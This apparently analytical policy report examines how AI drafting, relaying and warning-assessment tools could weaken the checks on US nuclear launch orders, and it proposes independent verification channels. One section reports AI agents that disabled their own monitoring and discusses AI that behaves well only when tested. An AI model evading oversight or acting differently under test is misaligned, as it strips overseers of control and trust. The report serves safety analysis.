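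The most important unknown is still whether command centers keep their authenticators only on sealed cards. If they do, drafting software could produce every part of an order except the authenticators that make it valid.

AI is more likely to influence an order's contents earlier, when planners design the options. STRATCOM's "adaptive planning" supplements the prepared strike plans with options tailored to a particular crisis, and Hays recommends using AI to help with it. A president who chose such an option would still be making the decision, and an officer might still type the message, but software would have helped select the targets. Hays puts acting on an AI-generated strike package without senior review in his highest risk category. He considers AI-assisted targeting a medium risk, partly because the software might misinterpret what leaders intended.

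### Does one system do all three?

Mishra and Reiner describe the AI now going into NC3 as narrow, with each tool built for a specific function. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into NC3's critical decision points, and attributes this to both prudence and "persistent strategic ambivalence".

This may not last. Mishra and Reiner expect military AI to develop into "highly integrated decision support platforms" that combine intelligence from many sources and produce several courses of action within seconds. Such platforms would join situation reporting to planning, and extending them to drafting would be a small step. Writing in September 2025, Mishra and Reiner deliberately left out more general AI. A few months later, Hays thought the NC3 equipment now being installed would probably still be in service when AI surpasses human abilities.

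The functions could also merge without anyone planning it. If separate offices bought a warning tool, a planning tool and a routing tool that all ran on the same underlying model or the same computers, all three would share any faults in that model or those computers. No public document shows that this is happening, but Hays complains that too many organizations share responsibility for modernizing NC3.

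### What US law covers

The main US law on the subject is section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, and it does mention the checks on orders. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text. It has two parts:

- **An opinion.** Congress thinks that AI could make strategic communications and early warning networks more secure and planning more efficient. It adds that "particular care" is needed to avoid putting the country's most critical strategic assets at greater risk.
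- **A policy.** AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The text names three areas of concern: the functioning of weapons, "the validation of communications from command authorities", and the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision.

Most of the preceding sections are about the second area of concern. A program that let a false order pass a crew's check would violate this policy even if it had no part in the decision to launch. But the section does not define validation, require any test or set a penalty, and its wording, "should not", is weaker than a ban.

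In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode interprets the section as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep control of critical decisions. Encode is a campaign group that helped develop the provision, so it had a reason to present the result as a success, but its interpretation seems fair. Under that interpretation, the same law encourages AI in the networks that report on a crisis and calls for AI not to weaken the checks on the orders that follow.

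#### The Senate committee's ban

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter rule in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act. The rule would prohibit the use of AI and autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. The language largely follows a bill that senior Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced two days before the committee finished its work, and the Republican majority accepted it.

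The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but it did include broader rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. These would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. Another provision would create a record of failures and near misses. These rules could be useful for NC3, but it isn't clear that they would apply to software that only formats or carries messages. They would also depend on the operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut by two-thirds.

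On the latest public evidence, the ban is not yet law. The House passed its version of the act by 216 to 212 in July (Chris Williams, Fox, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the full House's text with the Senate committee's, which suggests that the full Senate had not voted. Both chambers have to agree on one text, so negotiators could still drop or change the ban.

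### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the leaders of the United States and China had jointly said so. The statement was a political commitment that didn't define human control or provide a way to check whether either side was keeping to it.

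Little seems to have followed. Hays wrote in January 2026 that there were no binding international agreements "or even shared norms" on AI in nuclear decisions. The claim about norms is a little too strong, since the Lima statement at least begins one between two countries. Hays suggests that governments could ban fully automated launch decisions, formally require a person's involvement, and set up hotlines between AI systems to reduce the risk that machines start an escalation. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* still called for agreements that would turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards".

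STRATCOM's policy goes further than the Lima statement. In his 2025 testimony, Cotton said the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" seems to cover situation reporting, and "executing" seems to cover drafting and relay.

| Commitment | Decision to launch | Drafting and relay | Situation reporting |
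|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 (law) | Assumes that the president decides | AI should not compromise the validation of orders | Encourages AI in early warning, with care |
| Senate committee text (bill) | AI banned | Not named in the ban | Not named in the ban |
| US-China statement (political) | Human control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| STRATCOM policy (2025) | Human in the loop | Human in the loop for critical actions | Human in the loop for critical actions |

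### The gap in the rules

A government could obey a ban on AI deciding to launch and still automate almost everything around the decision. For example, software could assess a warning, summarize it for the president and offer three strike options. After the president picked one, software could write and send the order, and the crews would check the code and turn their keys. The Senate committee's ban would apparently permit this, because people made the decision and carried it out. But the president would have learned about the attack only through software, and the crews would have learned about the president's decision the same way.

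Automating the check of an order raises a similar difficulty. If a program, instead of two officers using a card, compared the authenticator in the message with a stored copy, the ban might not cover it, because the program would be verifying a decision rather than making one. Section 1638 would be relevant, but only as a policy that someone would have to interpret.

STRATCOM's policy leaves less of a gap, but an officer "in the loop" could either examine the evidence or just press a button to approve the software's output. Hays argues that nominal oversight often fails when people are short of time, overloaded or inclined to trust the machine. NIST withdrew a login method because people approved requests without comparing the codes, and those people had far less at stake and more time than an officer handling a launch order would.

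Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), says in *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* that the adoption of advanced AI tools is accelerating without matching governance or standardized testing. IST runs projects on this problem and so has some interest in emphasizing it, but the three rules in the table that apply only to the United States support his claim, since only one of them, the committee's unfinished bill, includes testing requirements.

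### Would AI in these roles help?

The disagreement is mostly about uses of AI outside the launch decision. Hays reports that most analysts want AI to assist people and not to hold launch authority, and STRATCOM's commanders say the same. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*, Cotton calls for "a human decision in the loop" and argues for using AI to gain a "decision advantage".

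#### Speed

Supporters hope faster processing will give leaders more time to think. Hays writes that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, which would allow longer conferences with more people on the call. If a president has six minutes to decide, saving two minutes in processing would add a third to that time.

AI could shorten the time people spend interpreting each signal, but not the wait for radar to confirm the satellite data, because radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. A system could appear much faster by declaring an attack on the satellite data alone, but it would lose the cross-check that exposed earlier false alarms. Hays similarly warns that acceleration may bypass the sensors needed to corroborate a first report. He cites the US cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 as an example of what can happen when people have less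 time to decide.

Correll makes a different argument for speed, based on competition. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he said that the first nation to make full and responsible use of AI for sensing, planning, and command and control would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". This may be right for conventional war, where the side that acts first often gains, but it is less convincing for nuclear retaliation, which depends on some forces and communications surviving an attack. Hays therefore thinks modernization should put resilience and redundancy ahead of speed.

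#### Catching errors

The better argument for AI may be that it could notice mistakes. Hays suggests that it could strengthen both halves of the always/never requirement by improving authentication and spotting anomalies. NORAD set a precedent after the 1980 false alarms, when it added simpler software to check its outgoing messages. A modern version might compare a draft order with a recording of the decision conference and alert the officers if the plan numbers differed. American crews don't have such a check on an order's meaning.

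A warning program would have to be very accurate, though. The military held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980, or about 98 a year. A program that wrongly confirmed 1 percent of them as attacks would produce roughly one false confirmation a year. People checking other sensors could still catch the error, but only if they didn't defer to the program. The current number of these conferences isn't public.

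It would also be hard to show that a program was accurate enough. Mishra and Reiner point out that military training data are limited. No nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so a program would have to learn to recognize one from tests and simulations. In 1979 a simulation was realistic enough to be mistaken for a real attack, and fighters took off in response.

Both papers also warn of deliberate interference, in which an enemy might corrupt the data a system learns from or feed it misleading signals. Mishra and Reiner describe reliably resisting such deception as an unsolved technical problem. Hays adds that allies who share data could spread an error to one another. He would allow AI into NC3 only if commanders could understand why it reached a conclusion and independent teams had tried to make it fail. He also suggests letting cleared specialists flag and correct its output, with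 a record of every change.

#### Where slowness is useful

Some delays in the system are intentional. Hays writes that the designers of permissive action links meant them to slow the process and leave time for a final human check. Automating such a step might remove a safeguard that looks like an inefficiency.

The balance of benefit and risk differs among the three functions. AI that monitors equipment or gives officers a second opinion on sensor data could be valuable, and officers could ignore it if it failed. The case for automated rerouting is good when an attack has damaged the network, but much weaker in peacetime, when the ordinary links work. Automated drafting offers the least benefit, because even an instantaneous program could save only the minute or so that the NMCC needs to send an order. Officers would also have to trust the program with the wording of a message that nobody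 can take back once the missiles have launched.

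## Which checks survive if one system drafts, carries and reports?

A check survives if it depends on something the automated system never handles, such as a code on an unopened card, a person who heard the president's decision, or a sensor that officers can consult directly. By that test, the crews' sealed codes protect best against a forged order. But a genuine order would still pass the code check if the president gave it because screens showed an attack that wasn't happening.

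The hypothetical system first carries orders and secure calls, then also writes the orders, and finally also processes the warning data and status reports. It could be a single program or a network of AI agents. Mishra and Reiner describe networks of specialized agents that divide up a task and coordinate their work. Such a network counts as one system here if a single cause could corrupt all of it, where "corrupt" means to make it produce false output, whatever the reason.

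### What each check depends on

The system gains one more power in each column of the table. The secrets in the last column are the codes on the president's card and the crews' cards.

| Check | The system only relays | It also drafts | It also reports | It can also reach the secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's card | Shows that the speaker has the card | Doesn't confirm that the draft contains the right plan | Doesn't show that the president has true information | Fails |
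| Sealed crew codes | Hold against an invented order, but may not reveal altered text | Hold if a person adds the code and can check the text | Can't reveal that the reasons for an order are false | Fail |
| Call-back | Works only on a line outside the system | Also needs someone who heard the decision | That person may honestly confirm a mistaken decision | Still works on an outside line, if the code isn't the only proof |
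| Backup paths | Help if the system doesn't run them too | All carry the same wrong draft | Reports on which paths work may be false | All carry the same false order with a valid code |
| Two-sensor warning | Unaffected | Unaffected, but doesn't check the order | Fails if officers see only the system's merged picture | No further change, because it uses no secret |

These entries rest on public descriptions of the checks, so a secret safeguard could change some of them. The military may also give AI these powers in a different order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI's role will grow first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. If so, the military would automate reporting, where codes help least, before drafting.

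### What stays out of reach

A system could carry every launch message for decades without learning the code on an unopened card. Old codes would not help it predict a new one, so even a very capable AI could only guess.

Hays describes another protection, split knowledge, in which no single person knows enough to complete a critical step alone. Planners designed it for people, but it would also work for software. A program that filled in the plan number and launch time but never held the authenticator could not produce a valid launch order by itself.

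The mix of existing equipment probably helps too. NC3 grew out of many separate programs over several decades, and Cortino and Murphy say that people often call it a "patchwork". This makes it hard to manage, but it also makes one fault less likely to spread through the whole system. That advantage may shrink because the Pentagon is moving NC3 communications onto internet-like networks and digital services. Cortino and Murphy note that some of these may be unproven under attack.

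### Where a true code doesn't help

Once someone at the command center opens the sealed card and adds its code to a draft, the card stops protecting the order. Crews will then treat the code as proof of whatever text comes with it, unless the code is mathematically tied to the text.

An officer who reads the draft before it is sent might catch a wrong plan. But an EAM isn't written in plain words, so the officer has to look up the plan number to know what it means. Looking it up in a printed book provides a check that doesn't depend on the drafting system. If the officer instead relies on that system to explain the message, the explanation may repeat the draft's mistake, and comparing the two won't reveal it.

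A call-back has a similar weakness. Suppose a bomber crew doubts an order and calls STRATCOM. If the system carries the call, the crew can't be sure they have reached STRATCOM. A separate line would connect them to a real officer, but an officer who knew of the order only from the system's log could confirm a false order in good faith. The call is a much stronger check if the person who answers heard the president give the order.

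Cancellations may be the hardest case, because they can be lost without any forgery. A crew can reject a false message when its code doesn't match, but it has no code to check when a message never arrives. Suppose the president orders a strike, learns of a mistake and calls it off, but the system fails to deliver the termination order. Every check on the original order would have worked correctly without revealing that the order had been cancelled.

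The effect of a lost message depends on how crews interpret silence. The bombers that SAC moved to their runways in 1961 would have turned back in flight unless they received a further order, so a lost message would have stopped the attack. A missile crew that has accepted a launch order presumably goes ahead unless it hears otherwise. Bomber crews also have hours in which a second message might reach them, while land-based missiles may leave their silos within minutes.

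Backup paths help against this kind of loss. If the system runs only the main network, a cancellation could still get through over another radio link.

### The odds of accepting a false order

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the dependence on one system matters. The figures are illustrations, since nobody has published real ones. Suppose that an order has to pass three checks, and that each check misses a false order once in 100 times. If the checks are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

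1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000.

Now suppose that all three depend on a system that is corrupt once in 1,000 times, and that a corrupt system defeats every check. The chance of accepting the false order is

1/1,000 + (999/1,000 × 1/1,000,000) = about 1 in 1,000.

The three checks are as good as before, but they hardly affect the result, because almost all of the danger comes from the system. If one of them is outside the system's reach, a corrupt system still has to get past it, and the chance becomes

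(1/1,000 × 1/100) + (999/1,000 × 1/1,000,000) = about 1 in 91,000.

The outside check doesn't have to be very good. If it missed one false order in ten instead of one in 100, the chance would be about 1 in 9,100. Making the whole system ten times less likely to be corrupt, with no outside check, would give about 1 in 9,900. A crude outside check therefore lowers the chance nearly as much as a tenfold improvement in the system, and it is probably much easier to show that the check works.

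The figure of 1 in 1,000 may be far too low, though, because it is based on the assumption that false orders and corruption of the system are unrelated. A system that drafts orders could itself be the source of a false one. The system might therefore be corrupt in half or more of the cases where a false order appears.

| Checks outside the system | If it is corrupt for 1 false order in 1,000 | If it is corrupt for half of false orders |
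|---|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 2 |
| One | About 1 in 91,000 | About 1 in 200 |
| Two | About 1 in 910,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| All three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A second outside check makes a tenfold difference under the first assumption and a hundredfold difference under the second. The more likely false orders are to come from the system itself, the less sensible it is to rely on a single sealed card.

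In another respect the model is too pessimistic, because a corrupt system wouldn't necessarily defeat every check it touched. A garbled draft might fail a crew's check even if the same system wrote and delivered it.

Adding checks also increases the chance of stopping a genuine order. If each check wrongly rejected one genuine order in 100, three checks would stop about 3 percent of genuine orders and four would stop about 4 percent. Moving an existing check out of the system's reach avoids this increase, provided the separate channel is as dependable as the old one.

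### Three ways a system could be corrupt

Which column applies depends partly on why the system is corrupt. It could be malfunctioning, a foreign government could have broken into it, or it could be an AI pursuing its own goals.

Independent checks should work well against a malfunction, which has no purpose and so isn't timed or adapted to get past the people checking. Its results can still look convincing, as the test data did in 1979. AI could add a new difficulty, because errors could spread and grow when several AI models feed information to one another, as the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

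A foreign intruder can wait for a crisis, when a false report would be most believable. Cortino and Murphy list "AI-enabled deception" among the threats NC3 must withstand, along with cyberattacks and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AI in an adversary's hands could create new threats to command and control. Hays imagines a crisis in Europe after months of cyberattacks in which attackers map weaknesses in NC3 and try to corrupt AI training data.

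But an intruder starts outside the system and may never gain access to all of it. A nuclear rival would usually have more reason to prevent an American launch than to cause one, because the missiles would probably land on its own territory. Intrusion by a rival therefore seems most dangerous to the "always" half of the always/never requirement, because it could suppress warnings or stop orders from being delivered. A third party that hoped to set two nuclear powers against each other would instead have reason to cause a launch.

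An AI pursuing its own ends would already have whatever access its operators had given it. It might also behave well whenever it was likely being tested, so years of good performance would be weaker evidence of reliability than they are for a radio or a radar. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that AI agents doing routine coding work had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them, and that it had no satisfying explanation yet (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Shanahan expects that enforcing limits on advanced agents will be far harder than directing them toward a task. Hays is concerned about a more distant possibility, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, and calls current NC3 "wholly unprepared" for it.

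Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that researchers and policymakers fixate on the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats. He discusses a King's College London study in which language models simulating international crises turned to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. Making choices in a simulation is very different from controlling a real launch system, and there is no public case of an AI in NC3 acting against its operators. Singer is probably right that a malfunction or a human misjudgment is the more likely danger today.

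The disagreement affects the choice of checks less than it might seem. A code that the system can't read protects against a forged order in all three cases. The system's own status reports may be good evidence that a cable has failed, but they are poor evidence that the system itself is sound. Geoffrey Forden of MIT, writing for PBS, made a similar point about a plan for the United States to share early-warning data with Russia. He thought Russia would never believe that the United States would pass on signs of its own attack.

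### A genuine order on a false picture

Suppose the system falsely reports hundreds of incoming missiles. The president consults advisers who see the same report, and orders retaliation. The president's reply matches the card, the command center encodes the right plan, and the crews' codes match. Someone calls the president back on a separate line, and the president confirms the order. The order's source, integrity, freshness and meaning are all correct, but the report that prompted it is false. An authenticator can't detect this because it doesn't test whether the report is true.

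A story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, suggests how such an order might come about. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes it from Robert Gates's memoir, and Gates had heard it from Brzezinski. A military assistant woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and decided to wait for confirmation before calling him. The assistant called again to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. A minute before he meant to call Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

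The story's date is doubtful. The Archive links it to the false alarm of November 9, 1979, but according to PBS that alarm began shortly before nine in the morning. The hour in the story fits the false alarm of June 3, 1980 much better, since SAC's display first showed missiles at about 2:26 a.m. that day. Gates, however, blamed exercise tapes, which fits only 1979. He or Brzezinski may have combined the two events.

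If the outline is right, Brzezinski asked for confirmation, as a careful recipient should. The second call made matters worse, presumably because it was based on the same false data as the first. The third call helped because it was based on different sensors.

#### When two sensors become one report

Sensors can be independent even when the reports based on their data are not. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system collates data from ground and space sensors, then communicates an assessment to the president and military leaders. An error in collating the data could affect the satellite and radar evidence at once. NORAD's Pathfinder, which also merges data from many sensors into one picture, raises the same concern.

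The effect on a decision can be large. Suppose that at some tense moment the odds of a real attack are 1 to 100,000. The satellites and the radars each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely showing an attack, and neither would miss a real one.

- If the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. Agreement between them makes an attack ten times more likely than a false alarm.
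- If both displays come from one program, and it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a false attack on both, a false alarm is about 100 times more likely than an attack.

Officers would see the same two displays in either case, so they would need to know how the data reached the screen to interpret them correctly.

Adding sensors may not solve the problem. Hays writes that the US military is deploying large networks of satellites faster than it can work out how to certify them for nuclear use. He asks how much weight officers should give to the satellites' lower-quality data, and how anyone can vouch for the result when AI helps combine that data. More satellites provide more observations to compare, but if one program does all the comparing, officers still receive only one assessment.

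#### How a false picture weakens other checks

False reports can also undermine two of the more useful human checks by making a false order seem justified. A convincing but false crisis would give an officer like General Kehler the explanation he was looking for. It might also lead commanders to raise the alert, after which submarine crews reportedly need no extra confirmation.

The false information might come from outside NC3. Shanahan considers it "all but certain" that AI will be used in neighboring systems, such as ordinary intelligence, surveillance and planning tools, and he worries that nuclear decision-makers may not know it has shaped what they believe. He also expects adversaries to use fabricated audio or video of leaders to distort their judgment during a crisis.

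This is a problem for any policy that relies on keeping a person in charge. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that it's unclear what meaningful human control means if leaders rely on assessments produced by AI. It also questions an assumption behind earlier safety reviews, that experts can test a technology adequately before they depend on it.

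### What can still contradict the picture

Checking raw sensor data has the best record, because it exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. This check would still work with an automated reporting system if officers could get the data without going through that system. It wouldn't help if the sensor itself was at fault. Forden writes that sunlight reflected from high clouds caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up. The Soviet Union later put warning satellites in a different orbit, apparently so that a second satellite could view the fields from another angle.

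People on site are a slower but useful source. The staff of a radar station know whether their radar is tracking anything, and a base commander knows whether the base has been hit. Their reports would be independent only if the staff read their own instruments and had a communications line that the system didn't control. The officer receiving a report would also need a way to verify who was speaking, because software can now imitate a voice.

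The lack of explosions is good evidence too. Hays describes a network of detectors, carried mainly on GPS satellites, that can locate nuclear detonations anywhere in the world. If the system predicted that missiles would land at a certain minute and nothing exploded, the prediction was probably wrong. But this evidence arrives too late to inform a decision to launch before an attack lands. Hays also writes that modernization of the detectors has lagged.

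All of these checks need time, and people have long argued about whether the president should have more of it. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts want to give up the option of launching promptly, so that a president would have to wait and might get better information in the meantime. Others reply that prompt options aren't dangerous in themselves, because the president can always choose to delay. They also think a president would be unlikely to take ambiguous warning data as proof of an all-out attack.

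Defense Secretary Harold Brown relied on a similar assumption in 1980. In a secret memo that Time quoted after its release, he told Carter that the automated parts of the warning system might occasionally produce misleading indications. But he saw "no chance" that "ambiguous computer information" would lead to irretrievable action, because people would read the data and recognize the problem.

Both arguments depend on the warning looking ambiguous, as it did in June 1980. A system that merged every source into one clear assessment would remove the contradictions that made officers suspicious then. This might happen even if the system worked as intended, because a clearer picture is one of the main reasons for buying it. Brown's confidence in people was reasonable when they could see that the sources disagreed, but it would be much less reasonable if they saw only a summary.

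War planning can also reduce the value of time. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair believed that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when war planners adopted the option of launching while under attack. Until then, more depended on confirming that a Soviet attack was in progress or had already happened.

Waiting also carries risk, because precautions taken during a false alarm can produce real signs of war. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect American bombers preparing for takeoff and raise their own alert, which could set off a chain reaction. A Pentagon official would not rule this out, and said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones. If Soviet officers did raise their alert, American sensors would correctly detect Soviet forces preparing, and an officer who checked the raw data would find evidence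 that seemed to confirm the original false alarm.

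## What would keep a verification channel independent?

A verification channel is independent if the fault or intruder behind a false order can't also produce the confirmation. Brewer's *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence* (2014), a Sandia presentation on weapon safety, uses a stricter definition, under which two things are independent if learning the state of one gives no information about the state of the other. Two copies of an order made from one draft fail that test, because an error in the first guarantees the same error in the second.

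### A five-part test

Statisticians normally establish independence from data, but nobody has a long record of false launch orders to analyze. Brewer recommends arguing instead from differences in function, timing and physical location. This approach works for launch orders if it is broken into five questions. The table shows the answers for how independent the crew's sealed card is of an automated system that drafts and carries the order.

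| Part | Question | The crew's sealed card |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Does the check use a secret that the drafting system can't read? | Yes, as long as the command center's matching card stays sealed |
| Path | Did that secret travel by a different route from the order? | Yes, the card arrived physically, before the order |
| Operator | Do different people run the check? | Partly: the crew compares the codes, but command center staff hold the matching card |
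| Software and supplier | Could one faulty program or company spoil both the order and the check? | Partly: the comparison needs no software, but the NSA makes both cards |
| Source of information | Does the check bring its own evidence of what the president decided and what is happening? | No |

The authentication card is most independent in its secret and its path, which matter most against forgery. Because the information behind it is the least independent, the card can't expose a misheard decision or a false warning.

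The operator question is there because people repeat their mistakes. In one of Brewer's examples, a single maintenance worker follows a faulty procedure and leaves three separate but identical valves open.

Shared suppliers are harder to spot. The NSA reportedly makes the president's card and the crews' cards. The codes are different, but a fault in how the agency generates them might affect both stages of authentication. Public sources don't establish whether the same equipment makes both. Brewer suggests finding such links by asking whether a change to the information that operates one safeguard would force a change to the other.

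### Paper codes at both ends

Lewis argues on Arms Control Wonk for comparing codes by eye. *An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical*, a causal analysis of a US missile launch, gives that argument some support. It rates the launch sites' procedures "fairly robust" against cyberattack, largely because people carry them out, the steps rarely change and the validation is mostly physical.

The remedy is to follow the same rule at the command center, so that no electronic copy of a code exists until an officer opens a card. This would keep the code away from a drafting system even if it ran every computer in the building. Brewer warns weapon designers against storing in advance any information that should come only from a deliberate human act, and a database of authenticators would do that.

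A code from a paper card does not protect the rest of the order once someone has added the code. The cards may also be unpopular. A study from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) recommends that nuclear modernization emphasize innovation over replacing Cold War systems. The cards are compatible with that advice, since a new network can carry a code that someone copied from a card. But a program manager could easily mistake them for one more outdated system.

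### Reading the order back

Before anyone opened the sealed card, an officer who hadn't written the order could decode the finished message with a printed codebook and tell the president in plain words what it would do. The president would then confirm or correct the order. This would catch a misheard choice or a drafting error, which an authenticator can't reveal.

Public accounts of the US decision conference don't describe a read-back, and the idea doesn't seem to have a prominent advocate. The closest existing arrangement is probably the French security chain, which is supposed to ensure that the forces do exactly what the president decided. In *Guarding the unthinkable*, Berghofer (2025) praises France for stating in its published Defence Code that this chain is separate from the one that carries out the order. She reports that French officials and experts argue that their approach wouldn't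 transfer to other countries.

A read-back doesn't test whether the president's information is true, and a president under pressure might say yes without listening. A 30-second read-back would also take up a twelfth of the time in a six-minute decision.

### Tying the code to the text

A tag computed from an order would expose any change made after the command center approved it. Simmons described such tags in the 1980s. More recently, Hayes has called for STRATCOM to measure how reliably its forces verify the integrity and authenticity of coded messages.

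Crews would need a machine to check the tag, but they could still compare the paper code by eye. The machine could be a small device that does nothing else. To pass the software and supplier part of the test, it would have to come from a company that did no work on the drafting system.

A tag protects an order from tampering even if the command center made a mistake in it, so the read-back has to come before the center adds the tag.

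### A route the drafting system can't touch

The most complete remedy is to call someone who heard the president's decision, using a line outside the system and a code that never appeared in the order. This would pass the first four parts of the test but only part of the fifth, because the person who answers knows what the president decided but may have believed the same false warning.

*An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical* makes a related proposal for warning data. Coordinated corruption of satellites and radars seems unrealistic, so the greater worry is the equipment that carries their data to the president. As a defense, the paper proposes sending other reports, such as those from aircraft, through separate sensors and communications with separate staff.

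Mike Wynne, a former Air Force secretary, suggested the more drastic step of returning to analog computers, whose fixed circuits nobody can reprogram remotely. Forden (2019) replies in *Arms Control Opportunities for Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command* that such machines could process far less information and would almost certainly require two entirely separate systems, one for data about the situation and one for sending emergency action messages (EAMs). For verification, though, needing two systems would be an advantage.

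A separate verification channel still needs a rule for when nobody answers. The US Air Force had one for its bombers, called "Fail Safe". Berghofer quotes a 1958 memorandum in which the Air Force chief of staff explained that bombers could take off on alert but would not continue to their targets "unless specifically instructed to do so". The bombers would turn back if no second message arrived, so the rule only works for weapons that can do that.

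### Keys that no computer stores

Forden, working at Sandia, assumes that intruders will eventually get into NC3 and asks how to keep them from using what they find. He proposes a physically unclonable function, a circuit that can be identified by tiny accidental differences in how it was made. A memory chip of this kind settles into almost the same pattern of ones and zeros each time it is switched on, but another chip from the same production run settles into a different pattern.

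Each warhead would use its own pattern to generate a private key whenever a message arrived, and would never store that key. The command center would lock the order with its own private key and the warhead's public key. The warhead would respond only if both keys were right. An intruder who stole the warheads' public keys from the command center would gain nothing, because those keys can only lock messages.

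The proposal leaves several problems unsolved, and Forden acknowledges most of them. The circuits would have to behave the same way for as long as the weapon lasts. Some researchers doubt that the circuits are unclonable, since someone who could query one without limit might learn enough to build a copy. Forden also sets aside the danger that hackers could convince leaders of an attack that isn't happening.

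For an automated command center, the biggest gap is the center's own private key. Forden says the key would need extreme care and might have a physically unclonable function of its own. But a drafting system with permission to sign orders could misuse the key without copying it, and every warhead would accept what the system signed.

Because each warhead has its own key, an order to 400 missiles would need at least 400 separately locked parts, which could not fit in a 150-character message. The idea seems better suited to unlocking weapons than to proving that an order is genuine.

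### What end-to-end tests measure

The STRATCOM instruction that Hayes obtained calls for tests that run from the transmission of a message to the release of a weapon. They do not cover anything before transmission, including the president's choice, the check of the president's card and the drafting of the order. A test that starts with an exercise EAM does not check whether the EAM is correct.

The instruction also keeps the crews' reliability separate from the weapons' reliability. In Hayes's example, a missile works 90 percent of the time and its crew receives and carries out a valid order 85 percent of the time. The chance of both is 76.5 percent (0.90 × 0.85), but war planners still use the 90 percent figure. Each armed service chooses its own method for calculating crew reliability, subject to STRATCOM's approval, so the services' figures may not be comparable.

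The instruction also includes no measures for AI errors, operating under cyberattack, or failures that spread through shared equipment. It dates from June 2020, and STRATCOM may have revised it since.

Reliable service in normal conditions doesn't show that channels are independent. General John Hyten, then STRATCOM's commander, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear forces once in 27 months, but that he couldn't "effectively explain" the system that made this possible. SAC's lines to Colorado presumably worked well too, until the morning in 1961 when a failure at the point where they met cut them all.

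A more relevant test would send exercise orders containing deliberate mistakes and count how many got through. To be 95 percent confident that a check misses fewer than one false order in 100, testers would need 299 trials in a row without a miss. For one in 1,000, they would need almost 3,000. Even then, a rare fault that disabled several checks at once might never appear.

This is also a problem for the proposal in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* that governments set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch and stop relying on promises of human oversight. Warhead designers already work to such a limit. According to Brewer, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. Designers can reach that figure with three safety subsystems that each fail less than once in 1,000 times, but only if the three are independent.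 A numerical limit for launch orders would be worth having, but it would also depend on the checks being independent, and people and software are harder to analyze than switches.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent examination of a country's nuclear weapons and the systems around them that looks for ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. Unlike outsiders, reviewers with security clearances could apply the five questions to real cable routes, contractors and code lists. Berghofer writes that only the United States is known to have conducted comprehensive reviews. The first was the FARR review, which led to the coded control devices on submarines.

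In February 2026, NTI and four partner organizations, one of them Chinese, called on every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its safeguards, possibly through an internal review. Their statement, *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (European Leadership Network, 2026), points out that each country could do this alone, without a treaty or verification. It also asked the five nuclear states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to consider a joint declaration of support at that spring's review conference.

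In September the Nuclear Threat Initiative asked for reviews that specifically cover AI. Isabelle Williams, a senior director there, argued that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. Earlier reviewers could also assume that a system would behave largely as its designers intended, but that assumption may no longer be safe.

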